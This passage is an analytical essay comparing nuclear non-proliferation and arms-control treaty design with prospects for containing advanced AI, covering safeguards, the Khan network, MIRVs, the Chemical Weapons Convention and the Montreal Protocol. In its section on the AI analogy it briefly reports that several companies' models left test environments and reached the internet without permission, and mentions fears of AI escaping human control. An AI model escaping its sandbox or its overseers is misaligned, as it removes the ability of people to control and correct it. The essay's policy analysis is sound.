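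Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that a 1949 American intelligence report gave 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most likely. The Soviet Union tested one a few months after the report, in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Toby Ord, another writer Hatz reviews, expects a secret AI project with security as good as Los Alamos's to leak about as fast as Los Alamos did. He concludes that the project's rivals would stay close behind, and that its developers should not put off safety research until just before they succeed.

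### Safeguards and suppliers

Physicists' knowledge spread within a few years, but the highly enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a nuclear weapon did not, because making either takes large, specialised plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded by governments in 1957, monitors these plants through a system of accounts and inspections known as safeguards. Each state declares its nuclear material and records where it goes. Inspectors compare the records with what they find, and use cameras and seals between visits.

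This method works well for detecting material missing from a declared plant but poorly for detecting undeclared plants. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which had been a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty throughout. In the same decade, the agency found that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. It responded with an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. States can decline the protocol, however, and Robichaud counts 140 where it is in force. States can also build enrichment plants for peaceful purposes, declare everything, and stop just short of a weapon without breaking any rule.

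Containment also depended on exporters, as India showed in May 1974. It had not signed the treaty, and it made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. That year a group of exporting countries published a "trigger list" of items they would sell only if the buyer accepted safeguards on them. A second group, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, began meeting in London. It included France, which was still outside the treaty and could otherwise have sold what the other members refused to.

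The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, published its guidelines in 1978. They are voluntary, and each member puts them into its own export law. The group added guidelines for dual-use equipment only in 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. In 2008 the members exempted India from one of their main conditions, which allowed it to buy reactors and fuel from them again.

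The best-known breach of these controls began before the group had agreed on any guidelines. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch firm that was helping to develop enrichment equipment. He took designs and a list of suppliers home to Pakistan, which used both. His network later sold equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It bought parts from firms in several countries, often through front companies in Dubai, and had others made in a Malaysian factory whose managers said they did not know what the parts were for. Officials in each country saw only some of the transactions, many of which looked innocent. American and British intelligence broke up the network after a ship carrying parts to Libya was stopped in October 2003.

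Robichaud thinks that the controls held up surprisingly well against Khan's network. Libya's experience supports this view, because it bought much of what it needed but never got a working plant. Iran is harder to count as a success, since its enrichment programme grew out of what the network sold it. The controls made the bomb slower and more expensive to get, which helped most against governments that weren't very capable or very committed.

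### Why nine countries and not twenty-five

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Peter Lavoy, a former American security official whom Robichaud quotes, used declassified documents to trace the warning to a secret study that McNamara had given Kennedy a month earlier. The study listed eight countries that might acquire weapons by 1973 and forecast that many more would follow as the cost fell by a factor of two to five.

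Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Of the eight countries in McNamara's study, China, India and Israel built them and still have them, South Africa built six and dismantled them, and Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any.

Kennedy's number looks better as a forecast of how many states could build a bomb. Robichaud estimates that about two dozen countries keep some ability to make one as a hedge. The forecasters were roughly right about how far the capability would spread, but they wrongly assumed that countries able to build a bomb would do so. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation to build one once it was physically able to.

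Scarce material therefore cannot be the whole explanation. It probably explains why no terrorist group has built a bomb and why poor countries found it so hard, but not why Japan and Germany, which have long had the industry and expertise, have not built one.

Alliances explain those two better. American protection meant that a bomb of their own would add less to their security, and the Soviet Union prevented its allies from building one. But alliances don't explain every case. Britain and France built bombs despite being American allies, and Sweden and Switzerland built none despite having no formal ally.

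An essay in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026, which Minval published in Russian, puts more weight on pressure and cost than on international institutions. South Korea and Taiwan stopped pursuing nuclear weapons after the United States threatened to withdraw military support and offered protection and access to its markets. Sweden and Switzerland decided that a bomb was too expensive. Argentina and Brazil turned towards regional cooperation when they became democracies, and South Africa dismantled its warheads as apartheid was ending. Libya gave in to years of American and British pressure. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which all acquired the bomb, wanted it enough to withstand whatever pressure they faced.

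The essay also credits Israeli air strikes with destroying the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. This overstates their effect in Iraq. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq's secret programme grew after the strike, and inspectors found it a decade later.

Robichaud suspects that a fourth factor, the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons, mattered even more than alliances, controls and pressure. The effect of a norm is hard to test, because a government that gives up a bomb because of its cost can say it did so on principle. The best evidence for a norm is that almost every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including many that no great power was threatening or protecting. Regional treaties banning nuclear weapons, such as the 1967 treaty for Latin America, also let neighbours reassure each other. But for most of these countries a bomb would have been expensive and not very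 useful, so they had little reason to build one even without the norm.

The explanations complement each other. Because the material was scarce, a weapons programme took years and needed large plants, which gave allies and rivals time to notice it and pressure the government. That pressure worked on governments that were undecided. If South Korea could have built a bomb in a garage in three months, the United States could not have threatened it in time. None of this kept existing arsenals small, and at the end of the Cold War the two superpowers had about 57,000 warheads between them.

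### Easy nukes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if the material had not been scarce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing one so far mainly by luck, because we can't uninvent a technology and we don't check whether it is dangerous before inventing it.

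Nick Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes", an imagined world in which people could release nuclear energy with ordinary household materials. Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have faced a much worse problem in that world. Someone else would eventually have made the discovery even if he had kept quiet, and any government he told would have had to ban common materials or watch everyone who owned them. Deterrence would not have helped much, since some people are willing to die. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, a country of fifty million would contain fifty such people.

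Bostrom argues that a world with such a technology would probably be devastated unless it had very effective policing and some way to make states cooperate. His thought experiment doesn't show that any such technology exists or how likely we are to find one, and the urn analogy leaves out that researchers often have some idea of what they are about to find. The thought experiment also assumes that defence is impossible, but the same advances in biology that help someone make a pathogen might help others detect it.

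The nuclear record depends heavily on physics. Alliances, sanctions and norms act on governments, and they could contain the bomb because only governments could build one. Nobody in 1933 knew that only governments would be able to. We can therefore learn little from the nuclear record about how well the same policies would work on a weapon that small groups could make. Ten times as many inventions per decade would mean more chances for such a weapon to appear.

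### Uranium and computer files

AI company leaders often compare their work with the atomic bomb. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has compared himself to Szilard, and Sam Altman of OpenAI often mentions the IAEA when asked how to regulate AI. The *Foreign Affairs* essay describes both technologies as powerful, hard to control and usable for good or harm, but argues that AI would be much harder to contain.

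One reason is that people can copy AI models. The nuclear powers can count their bombs, and a state that gives one away has one fewer. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, known as its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model without having paid to train it. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian summary of the essay, emphasises that people can also transfer models and adapt them. If a developer publishes the weights, as makers of "open" models do, nobody can recall them or destroy every copy, whereas South Africa could take apart all six of its warheads. A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model, and a government with few chips could run only a few copies at a time.

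Open models are not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open and the leading American ones closed, so this is also a rough estimate of the lag between open and closed models. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated a shorter lag of about three months for open models from all countries. Both estimates rely on benchmarks and may understate the gap if developers of open models train with the benchmarks in mind.

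A company might plan to build a dangerous capability first, keep it private, and use its lead to make the technology safe. If downloadable models are seven months behind the best closed ones, the company has about that long before anyone can download something similar and remove the safeguards. It may have less time, because its closest competitors are other companies with closed models, which could be only weeks behind. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took almost three years to negotiate. If a treaty on the new technology took anywhere near that long, a plan to keep the capability private until states agreed would fail.

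Private companies build AI, while governments built the bomb and still own every nuclear weapon. The *Foreign Affairs* essay draws this contrast and adds that companies are developing AI faster than states can regulate it. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their best models' weights secret, which helps containment, but they also have reasons to sell access as widely as possible, and some gain by giving models away. Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) recalls that ChatGPT had a million users within days and 100 million within months. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a model, with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. The two decisions are more alike in how they concentrate power than in how dangerous they are, because a released model does harm only through what people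 later do with it.

*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. One good reason to accept this view is that a government cannot credibly promise other states that its companies will hold back unless it can make them do so.

The range of civilian uses may be the most serious difference between AI and nuclear technology. Civilian nuclear power uses a few kinds of plant, and inspectors know which of them could make bomb material. An AI model that finds security flaws for a company to fix can also find them for an attacker. Robichaud adds that experts worry about civilian systems that escape human control, so even perfectly separating military from peaceful uses would leave much of the danger. There is also no consensus yet on which AI activities inspectors should look for.

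General usefulness also weakens voluntary restraint, which did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Sweden could give up the bomb and lose very little, whereas a country that gave up advanced AI might miss out on better medicine and faster economic growth while its neighbours gained both.

The comparison works best for advanced chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make. ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced machines for printing them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and Nvidia designs the ones that AI developers most want. Large data centres are also hard to hide. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, under rules it has revised repeatedly. Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind has proposed letting only states with adequate domestic regulation own powerful chips, on the model of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

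Kahn and Horowitz, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, accept that chips are the closest equivalent to uranium or plutonium, but argue that governments cannot keep any AI input from others as completely. Chips do not give off radiation, so hidden stocks are harder to detect. The amount of computing needed for a given capability also keeps falling. If it falls threefold a year, a model that needs 27,000 chips today will need 9,000 next year and 1,000 in three years. No comparable trend has reduced the amount of uranium in a bomb. Chip controls can therefore delay a rival that wants the best models, but they become steadily less effective at denying anyone a fixed capability.

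The *Foreign Affairs* essay also points out that AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Several companies have recently reported that their models left test environments and got onto the internet without permission, but these incidents did no large-scale harm, and the essay argues that they probably won't create lasting political pressure. That may be right, but a shock wouldn't guarantee control either, since the plans of 1946 failed even after a warning as clear as Hiroshima.

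Hatz defends the analogy against most of these objections. She found that writers often use it for purposes that do not require the two technologies to be alike: to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn what would not work, or to make ambitious proposals thinkable. It is useful to know, for example, that the IAEA's methods would fail on software. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not support expecting AI to stay in few hands because nuclear weapons did.

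### How long a lead would last

Faster invention shortens the time a technology can be contained if the followers speed up along with the leader. If every step the Soviet Union took toward an atomic bomb between July 1945 and August 1949 had gone ten times as fast, the American monopoly would have lasted about five months.

Some of those tasks might not have sped up, however. Let *W* be the part of the catching-up time that consists of thinking and design, and *B* the part that consists of mining, building and running plants. At an acceleration factor of *a*, a lead lasts

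*W*/*a* + *B*

if only the thinking gets faster. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the Soviet Union's four years were half *W* and half *B*. With *a* = 10 the lead would last 2.2 years, so a tenfold speed-up in research would not even halve it. This is another reason to expect uranium to remain a better choke point than ideas. For a technology that consists mostly of software, *B* is small for anyone who already has the chips, and the lead shrinks almost in proportion to *a*.

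Acceleration also makes each month of a lead more significant. If technology moved ten times as fast and open models stayed seven months behind, the gap would equal almost six years of progress at the old pace. A leader that far ahead might have defences against whatever its followers could build. It might also be able to dominate them, and rivals who expected this would have a strong reason to steal its model weights or attack first.

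The difficulty of acquiring a dangerous technology would also decline faster. According to McNamara's study, many more countries would acquire the bomb if it became cheaper. If a weapon cost a billion dollars and its price halved every ten years, it would take about a century to fall to a million dollars, which many private groups could afford. If technology advanced ten times faster, this would take a decade, and governments trying to contain the weapon would have that long to go from watching a few dozen states to watching thousands of organisations.

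New technology would also help with monitoring. Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describes a contest between technologies that help states hide a nuclear programme and technologies that help others detect one. Faster research would speed up both, and it isn't clear which would gain more. Detection is at a disadvantage because a new sensor is little use until somebody has installed it and governments have agreed to act on what it finds.

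A few months' delay could still be worth having. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, seven months would let its developer warn the companies responsible and give many of them time to issue repairs. If a model could help someone design a pathogen, the same delay might give public health agencies time to improve their screening and stockpile treatments. AI could also do some of this defensive work, and if it made the work ten times faster, seven months might achieve what once took almost six years. The delay would be worth much less for measures that require legislation.

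Secrecy also does harm during the delay. In their study of the 1946 plans, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that it can badly damage deliberation within an organisation and the trust that cooperation needs. Defenders can't repair a flaw that nobody tells them about, and a rival who notices that publication has stopped may conclude, as Flyorov did, that a secret weapons programme is under way.

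## How new technology outruns an agreement, and how drafting can resist

Containment mostly gives states time to agree on limits. The third premise is that such agreements go out of date as technology changes, so faster change would make this happen sooner. Some twentieth-century limits went out of date within a few years, while others have hardly aged. Much of the difference comes from how their drafters described what they were limiting.

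### Acting too early or too late

The pacing problem has two parts. Governments may take years to write a rule for a new technology, and the rule may then fit worse every year. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) gives examples of old rules that no longer fit. Maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, and many countries' traffic laws make it a crime to leave a car unattended. These rules are awkward for ships without crews and cars without drivers. A legislature can fix such a rule by changing a few words, but the parties to a treaty have to agree on the new words and then, usually, ratify them.

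Writing the rules earlier does not solve the problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the harm is clear, people and industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Chesterman's example of acting too late is social media, which governments are struggling to control after two decades of inaction. A 1984 American law against computer crime shows the risk of acting early. Under its literal wording, people could be jailed for sharing a password with their spouse.

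Faster invention would shorten the period when governments know enough about a technology to regulate it and can still change it, though perhaps not in proportion. A technology becomes hard to change as people adopt it, and adoption would probably speed up less than invention. Governments have less time to limit weapons, because a limit can become unworkable as soon as one country finishes its tests.

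Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct. Treaty drafters have found several ways to write such agreements, but they first had to learn how rivals get around limits.

### How rivals get past a limit

New technology outruns an agreement in three main ways. Rivals may put their effort into something the agreement does not limit, as navies did with heavy cruisers after 1922. The items it limits may change in kind, so that the same number can do much more. A new substance or device may also fall outside a list or definition, as Germany claimed its chlorine cylinders did in 1915.

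A change in the kind of technology is especially difficult because both sides can stay within every numerical limit in the agreement even when it no longer serves its purpose. The best-documented example is the missile with several warheads.

### Several warheads on one missile

A MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle) lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The United States began testing MIRVs in 1968. SALT I's 1972 freeze on launchers did not limit MIRVs.

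The table shows the Pentagon's published estimates of strategic warheads, which include bombs carried by aircraft.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1970 | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| Mid-1972, just after SALT I | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| Mid-1975 | 8,500 | 2,500 |
| Start of 1978 | 9,000 | just over 4,000 |
| Start of 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 |

These counts are rough. In a June 1972 letter cited in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016), Henry Kissinger's deputy put the totals for missiles alone at about 5,900 American and 3,700 Soviet warheads. By the Pentagon's figures, the American total rose by more than half under the freeze and the Soviet total nearly tripled. Most of the American increase came by 1975, while the Soviet increase came after the country's first MIRVs entered service in 1974.

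Miller and Arbatov (2021), in *Nuclear Perils in a New Era*, still give the freeze some credit because the number of launchers permanently stopped rising, though they accept that the number may have been about to level off anyway.

The extra warheads also made a surprise attack more tempting. Suppose two countries each have a thousand missiles in silos, and an attacker needs to aim two warheads at a silo to be confident of destroying it. With one warhead per missile, the attacker could fire everything it had and destroy only half of the other side's missiles. With ten warheads per missile, it could attack all thousand silos with two hundred missiles and keep eight hundred in reserve. An official U.S. Department of Defense history similarly estimates that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with large payloads could have destroyed America's best land-based missiles.

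American officials foresaw the problem. In 1969 the US arms control agency predicted that the largest Soviet missile could carry eight warheads by 1978, so 400 of these missiles could deliver 3,200 warheads. Gerard Smith, who directed the agency and led the SALT delegation, proposed that both sides stop where they were, which would have ruled out MIRVs.

A ban on MIRVs was also urgent for a technical reason, because it would be easy to check only if it came before either side had finished testing. Satellites and radar could detect test flights, but once a country had finished them, only inspectors could find out how many warheads a missile carried, and the Soviet Union would not admit inspectors. The United States had flown seven tests of land-based missiles with MIRVs by June 1969 and completed its testing in the summer of 1970.

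Nixon forbade Smith to present the proposal. In April 1970 each government offered a ban that favored itself. The American offer banned testing and deployment but not production, and it required inspections. The Americans had nearly finished testing, so they could have gone on manufacturing. The Soviet offer banned production and deployment but not testing, and it included no inspections. The Soviets had not started testing, so they could have caught up.

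Kieninger argues that Kissinger designed the American offer to satisfy Congress and fail in Moscow. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled Kissinger joking that the Soviets were very smart to suggest banning something only the Americans had (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2009).

The American government had reasons for refusing to ban MIRVs besides wanting to stay ahead. MIRVs were a cheap way to get through Soviet missile defences and to answer a Soviet programme that was producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year. Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) points out that the ABM Treaty largely removed the first reason but not the second. William Hyland, one of Kissinger's close aides, later called the refusal the key decision of SALT I. He also doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced both a MIRV ban and a tight limit on missile defence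 through the Pentagon and then persuaded Moscow to agree.

In May 1973, with Soviet tests about to begin, Kissinger proposed a freeze that would have let the United States keep MIRVs on its land-based missiles while stopping the Soviet Union from testing its own. Brezhnev refused. Kissinger admitted privately that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In November 1974, Brezhnev and President Ford agreed that each side could have 1,320 launchers with MIRVs. Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs in 1969 and 1970. In the *Retrospectives* article, the arms control analyst Michael Krepon is unimpressed by this regret, since everyone involved had known what would happen.

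The United States would not give up MIRVs while it was ahead, and the Soviet Union would not agree to a ban that kept it behind. Kieninger thinks the best chance for a ban was in 1969, though his evidence is mostly American and he accepts that nobody knows whether Moscow would have agreed. That chance was brief because American testing took only about two years, and the invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the start of talks until more than half of that time had passed. If testing had gone ten times faster, negotiators would have had about ten weeks from the first test to the last.

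Drafters later found a way to count warheads without opening the missiles. Under SALT II, if either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. The rule relied on evidence that satellites and radar could collect. SALT I did not cover MIRVs because at least the American government did not want it to, so better drafting would have required a change in American policy first.

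### Banning a purpose

A drafter can also avoid naming the technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993 and in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by their purpose. It defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Any such chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar formula for germs and toxins.

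This definition covers compounds that nobody has made yet, so chemists cannot evade it by inventing new ones. It also covers ordinary chemicals such as chlorine, which factories and waterworks use in huge quantities but which becomes a chemical weapon when dropped on people. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the convention, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. The Syrian government denied the attack rather than arguing, as Germany had in 1915, that the rules allowed gas released from cylinders.

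This definition would not become obsolete even if chemistry advanced ten times faster, so the third premise is much weaker for a ban on a purpose than for a cap on a device.

A ban that depends on purpose is less precise, because inspectors can identify a chemical but cannot see what its owner intends, and governments can disagree about which purposes are permitted. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages, more than 120 of whom died. Russia could describe this as law enforcement, which the Chemical Weapons Convention permits. It took until December 2021 for the convention's members to decide, by a vote, that law enforcement did not include spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

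### Lists that states can amend

Because inspectors need something definite to look for, the Chemical Weapons Convention also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that governments must declare. These lists go out of date. Soviet chemists began developing a family of nerve agents known as novichoks in the 1970s. One of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, helped reveal the programme in 1992, before the convention opened for signature, and in 2008 published what he said were the chemical structures. The lists still included no novichoks in March 2018, when attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in the English city of Salisbury.

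The attack was illegal even though novichoks were not on the lists, because the general definition covered the poison. But adding novichoks to the lists would make the rules for declaring and inspecting them much clearer.

Governments can change the lists without ratifying a new treaty. A member proposes a change, and the organisation's executive council recommends whether to adopt it. If the council is in favour and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a member objects, the full conference of members decides. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding novichoks in October 2018, and Russia then made its own proposal. In November 2019 the conference adopted versions of both, the first changes ever made to the lists, and they took effect in June 2020.

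The process took twenty months from the first proposal. That is quick for diplomacy, but if chemistry advanced ten times faster, those twenty months would bring as much change as nearly seventeen years do now. The general definition would then matter more, because it would still cover new chemicals that had not yet been added to the list.

A list is more precise than a purpose, but amending it this way takes some control away from governments. A government that fails to object in time must accept a change its parliament may never have discussed. People can also learn from a published list of poisons which ones work, which is partly why governments had avoided talking about novichoks.

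### Tightening limits without a new treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, allows its parties to change its limits. Chesterman calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. The limits were modest at first. Rich countries agreed to halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s, and to freeze their use of three related chemicals called halons.

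The parties can speed up cuts in a substance that the protocol already controls by making an "adjustment". They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority can decide if it includes most of the developing countries and most of the others. The adjustment binds every party about six months after the official notice, without ratification. Controlling a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

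At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol adjusted the cut in CFCs from a half to a complete phase-out by 2000, which took effect in March 1991. They also amended the protocol to add other substances, including carbon tetrachloride, but the amendment did not enter into force until August 1992. In November 1992 they adjusted the phase-out date for rich countries again, to 1996.

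Panels of experts on science, environmental effects, and technology and economics report to the parties at least every four years. These reports give governments a regular occasion to reconsider the limits. Since governments have already agreed on who will write each assessment, they argue about whether to act on it.

The Montreal Protocol was less suited to dealing with the chemicals that replaced CFCs. Manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Because these were not on the protocol's list of controlled substances, the parties needed another amendment, which they adopted at Kigali in 2016 and which took effect in 2019. Manufacturers had moved to what the agreement did not restrict, as the admirals had in the 1920s, although in this case they were following the rules as intended.

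Adjustment under the Montreal Protocol requires governments to give up more control than amending a list of poisons does. A majority can in principle impose a cut on a country that voted against it, though the parties have always adjusted by consensus. Governments accepted this when substitutes for CFCs were becoming available and no country expected giving up CFCs to weaken it militarily. It is hard to imagine the United States or the Soviet Union letting other countries vote to reduce its missiles. Expert panels might be easier to copy because their findings are not binding.

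### Agreeing for a fixed term

Governments that cannot foresee how an agreement will turn out can also agree for a few years and plan to renegotiate. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2001) models when this makes sense. States in the model do not know at first how an agreement will divide the gains between them, but they learn over time, and a fixed term lets them use what they have learned to rebalance the deal. But each renegotiation takes time and effort, so a short term is more worthwhile when uncertainty about the division of gains is large relative to that burden.

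In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) tested a related model on a random sample of agreements from four areas of international relations. As the model predicted, states used fixed-term agreements more often when uncertainty was greater and when they were more risk-averse, and less often when renegotiating was more burdensome.

A simpler calculation, not Koremenos's own, suggests what faster technology would do to the best length of a term. Suppose that an agreement fits perfectly when states sign it, and that the yearly harm from poor fit then grows steadily, by *k* each year at the old pace of technology and by *ak* at an acceleration factor of *a*. If each negotiation costs *C* and the term is *L* years, the average cost per year is

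*akL*/2 + *C*/*L*

This is lowest when *L* is the square root of 2*C*/(*ak*). If technology moves ten times faster, the best term is about a third as long, not a tenth. A five-year agreement would shrink to about nineteen months. States would accept a worse fit to avoid negotiating constantly.

The result assumes that harm builds up gradually. If an agreement works well until someone builds a weapon it does not cover, and the harm is then enormous, states would have to renegotiate before the weapon is built, however difficult that is.

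In Koremenos's model, states learn less about how an agreement is working when many other things affect the outcome. If much else were changing at the same time, governments might reach the end of a short agreement without knowing whether it had helped.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's twenty-five years

Koremenos's main example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Neither the first American draft, in 1965, nor the Soviet draft of 1967 had a time limit. Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* shows that European governments objected partly because nuclear technology was changing so fast. A West German official worried that his country's industry would fall behind. Switzerland thought a permanent commitment was hardly conceivable in a field developing so rapidly and unpredictably. The Italian delegate compared such a commitment to putting future generations in "an iron corset" that might burst.

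Italy wanted the treaty to renew automatically after each term and to let any party leave easily on six months' notice. The Soviet Union rejected the easy exit. West Germany preferred a term of five to ten years. The negotiators settled on twenty-five, after which a conference would decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. According to one historian of the talks, they chose twenty-five because the nuclear age was about that old. The term was unusually long. Onderco cites a finding by Koremenos that about half of international security treaties have limited terms, which average five years.

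By the time the conference met in New York in 1995, American protection, military aid and changed attitudes to the bomb had reassured the Europeans. The remaining opposition came mostly from developing countries, which complained that the nuclear powers had not disarmed. Some wanted to extend the treaty for twenty-five years at a time, so that they could threaten not to renew it.

The treaty allowed a majority to decide on its extension, but the parties wanted consensus on such an important question, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*. On 11 May they extended the treaty indefinitely. They also adopted a stronger review process, principles on disarmament and a resolution on the Middle East aimed mainly at Israel's weapons. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, judged that perhaps a third of the parties would not have supported the extension without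 these side decisions.

This fits Koremenos's theory fairly well. States limited the term while they were uncertain who would gain, and removed the limit once they knew more. But the conference could only decide how long the treaty would last and could not rewrite its terms, so the losers had to settle for promises. *A Subtle Call to Greatness* argues instead that after the Soviet collapse the United States was powerful enough to make permanent an arrangement that many governments thought unjust. Both explanations can be true, since the parties had learned both who gained from the treaty and who could put pressure on whom.

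A fixed term gives the weaker side bargaining power when the term ends. Dissatisfied members lost that power when the parties made the treaty permanent, and were left with conferences every five years and the right to withdraw.

### Leaving an agreement

Most arms treaties let a party leave if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention require three months' notice, and the ABM Treaty and START I required six. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear power has signed, requires a year's notice and keeps a party bound if it is at war when the year ends.

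Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined the exit clauses of eight treaty regimes. None set conditions for ending the agreement once it had achieved its purpose, and any plan to lift a limit on AI would need such conditions. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement, which would be longer than the notice required in only about 28% of a sample of 86 international agreements.

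Governments have rarely used withdrawal clauses in arms control, but some of the exceptions are important. The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it was leaving the ABM Treaty, arguing that it needed defences against missiles from terrorists and rogue states. North Korea gave notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, then suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and that only one day of the notice period remained. Many members still do not accept that it left legally. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, notes that the withdrawal brought North Korea only sanctions, whereas Iran has suffered military strikes while remaining a member.

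Technological change by itself is a weak legal ground for leaving a treaty that has no exit clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a party to cite a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential reason for agreeing, and the change radically transforms what the party still has to do. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use this rule to escape a treaty with Czechoslovakia about dams on the Danube. Hungary had cited advances in environmental knowledge, among other things. The court found that these advances were not completely unforeseen and that the treaty had clauses for taking them into account. A flexible clause can therefore make it harder to argue that a treaty has become obsolete.

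If invention sped up tenfold, six months' notice before leaving an agreement would allow as much technological change as five years did before, so a government that feared a new weapon would want to leave sooner. The other parties use those six months to find out what is wrong and try to change its mind, and they could not do that ten times faster. A shorter notice period would make governments more willing to join but leave less chance of saving the agreement.

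### Changes that create winners and losers

All these clauses work best for kinds of change that drafters can describe in advance, such as a new poison or evidence that a cut should come sooner. They help less when a new technology favours one side, because a government that expects to lead will resist a limit it might have accepted earlier.

Expectations about power also affect the original bargain. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state which expects to grow stronger gives something up by accepting terms that make an agreement hard to leave, because it may later be able to get a better deal. Rapid invention could give several governments that expectation at once, since each could hope to make the next breakthrough.

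Uncertainty about who will benefit can also make agreement easier, because a government might accept an equal rule as insurance against losing. Such an agreement runs into trouble when the uncertainty ends, as the 1899 ban on dropping bombs from the air did.

In 1972 the ABM Treaty's drafters tried to deal with this by attaching a statement about future missile defences based on "other physical principles", such as lasers. If anyone created such defences, the two governments would discuss specific limits on them. Under the usual interpretation, until they agreed on those limits, neither could deploy the defences, or develop or test them except at fixed sites on land.

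In October 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to build missile defences in space, announced that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed it to develop and test them after all. Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the treaty, and many senators rejected this interpretation. Reagan said his programme would stay within the old interpretation for the time being, but insisted that the new one was correct. The Clinton administration returned to the old interpretation in 1993, nine years before the United States left the treaty.

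## How fast can states negotiate?

Good drafting can make an agreement last longer, but it doesn't shorten the negotiations. The fourth premise is that negotiation will speed up less than technology does. Whether that is right depends on which parts of a negotiation take the most time.

### The steps of a negotiation

Negotiating time covers only the period when governments bargain with each other and work out how to check compliance. Before that, each government has to recognise a problem and settle its own position. Afterwards, legislatures ratify the agreement and governments carry it out, which may mean cutting up missiles or burning chemical agents.

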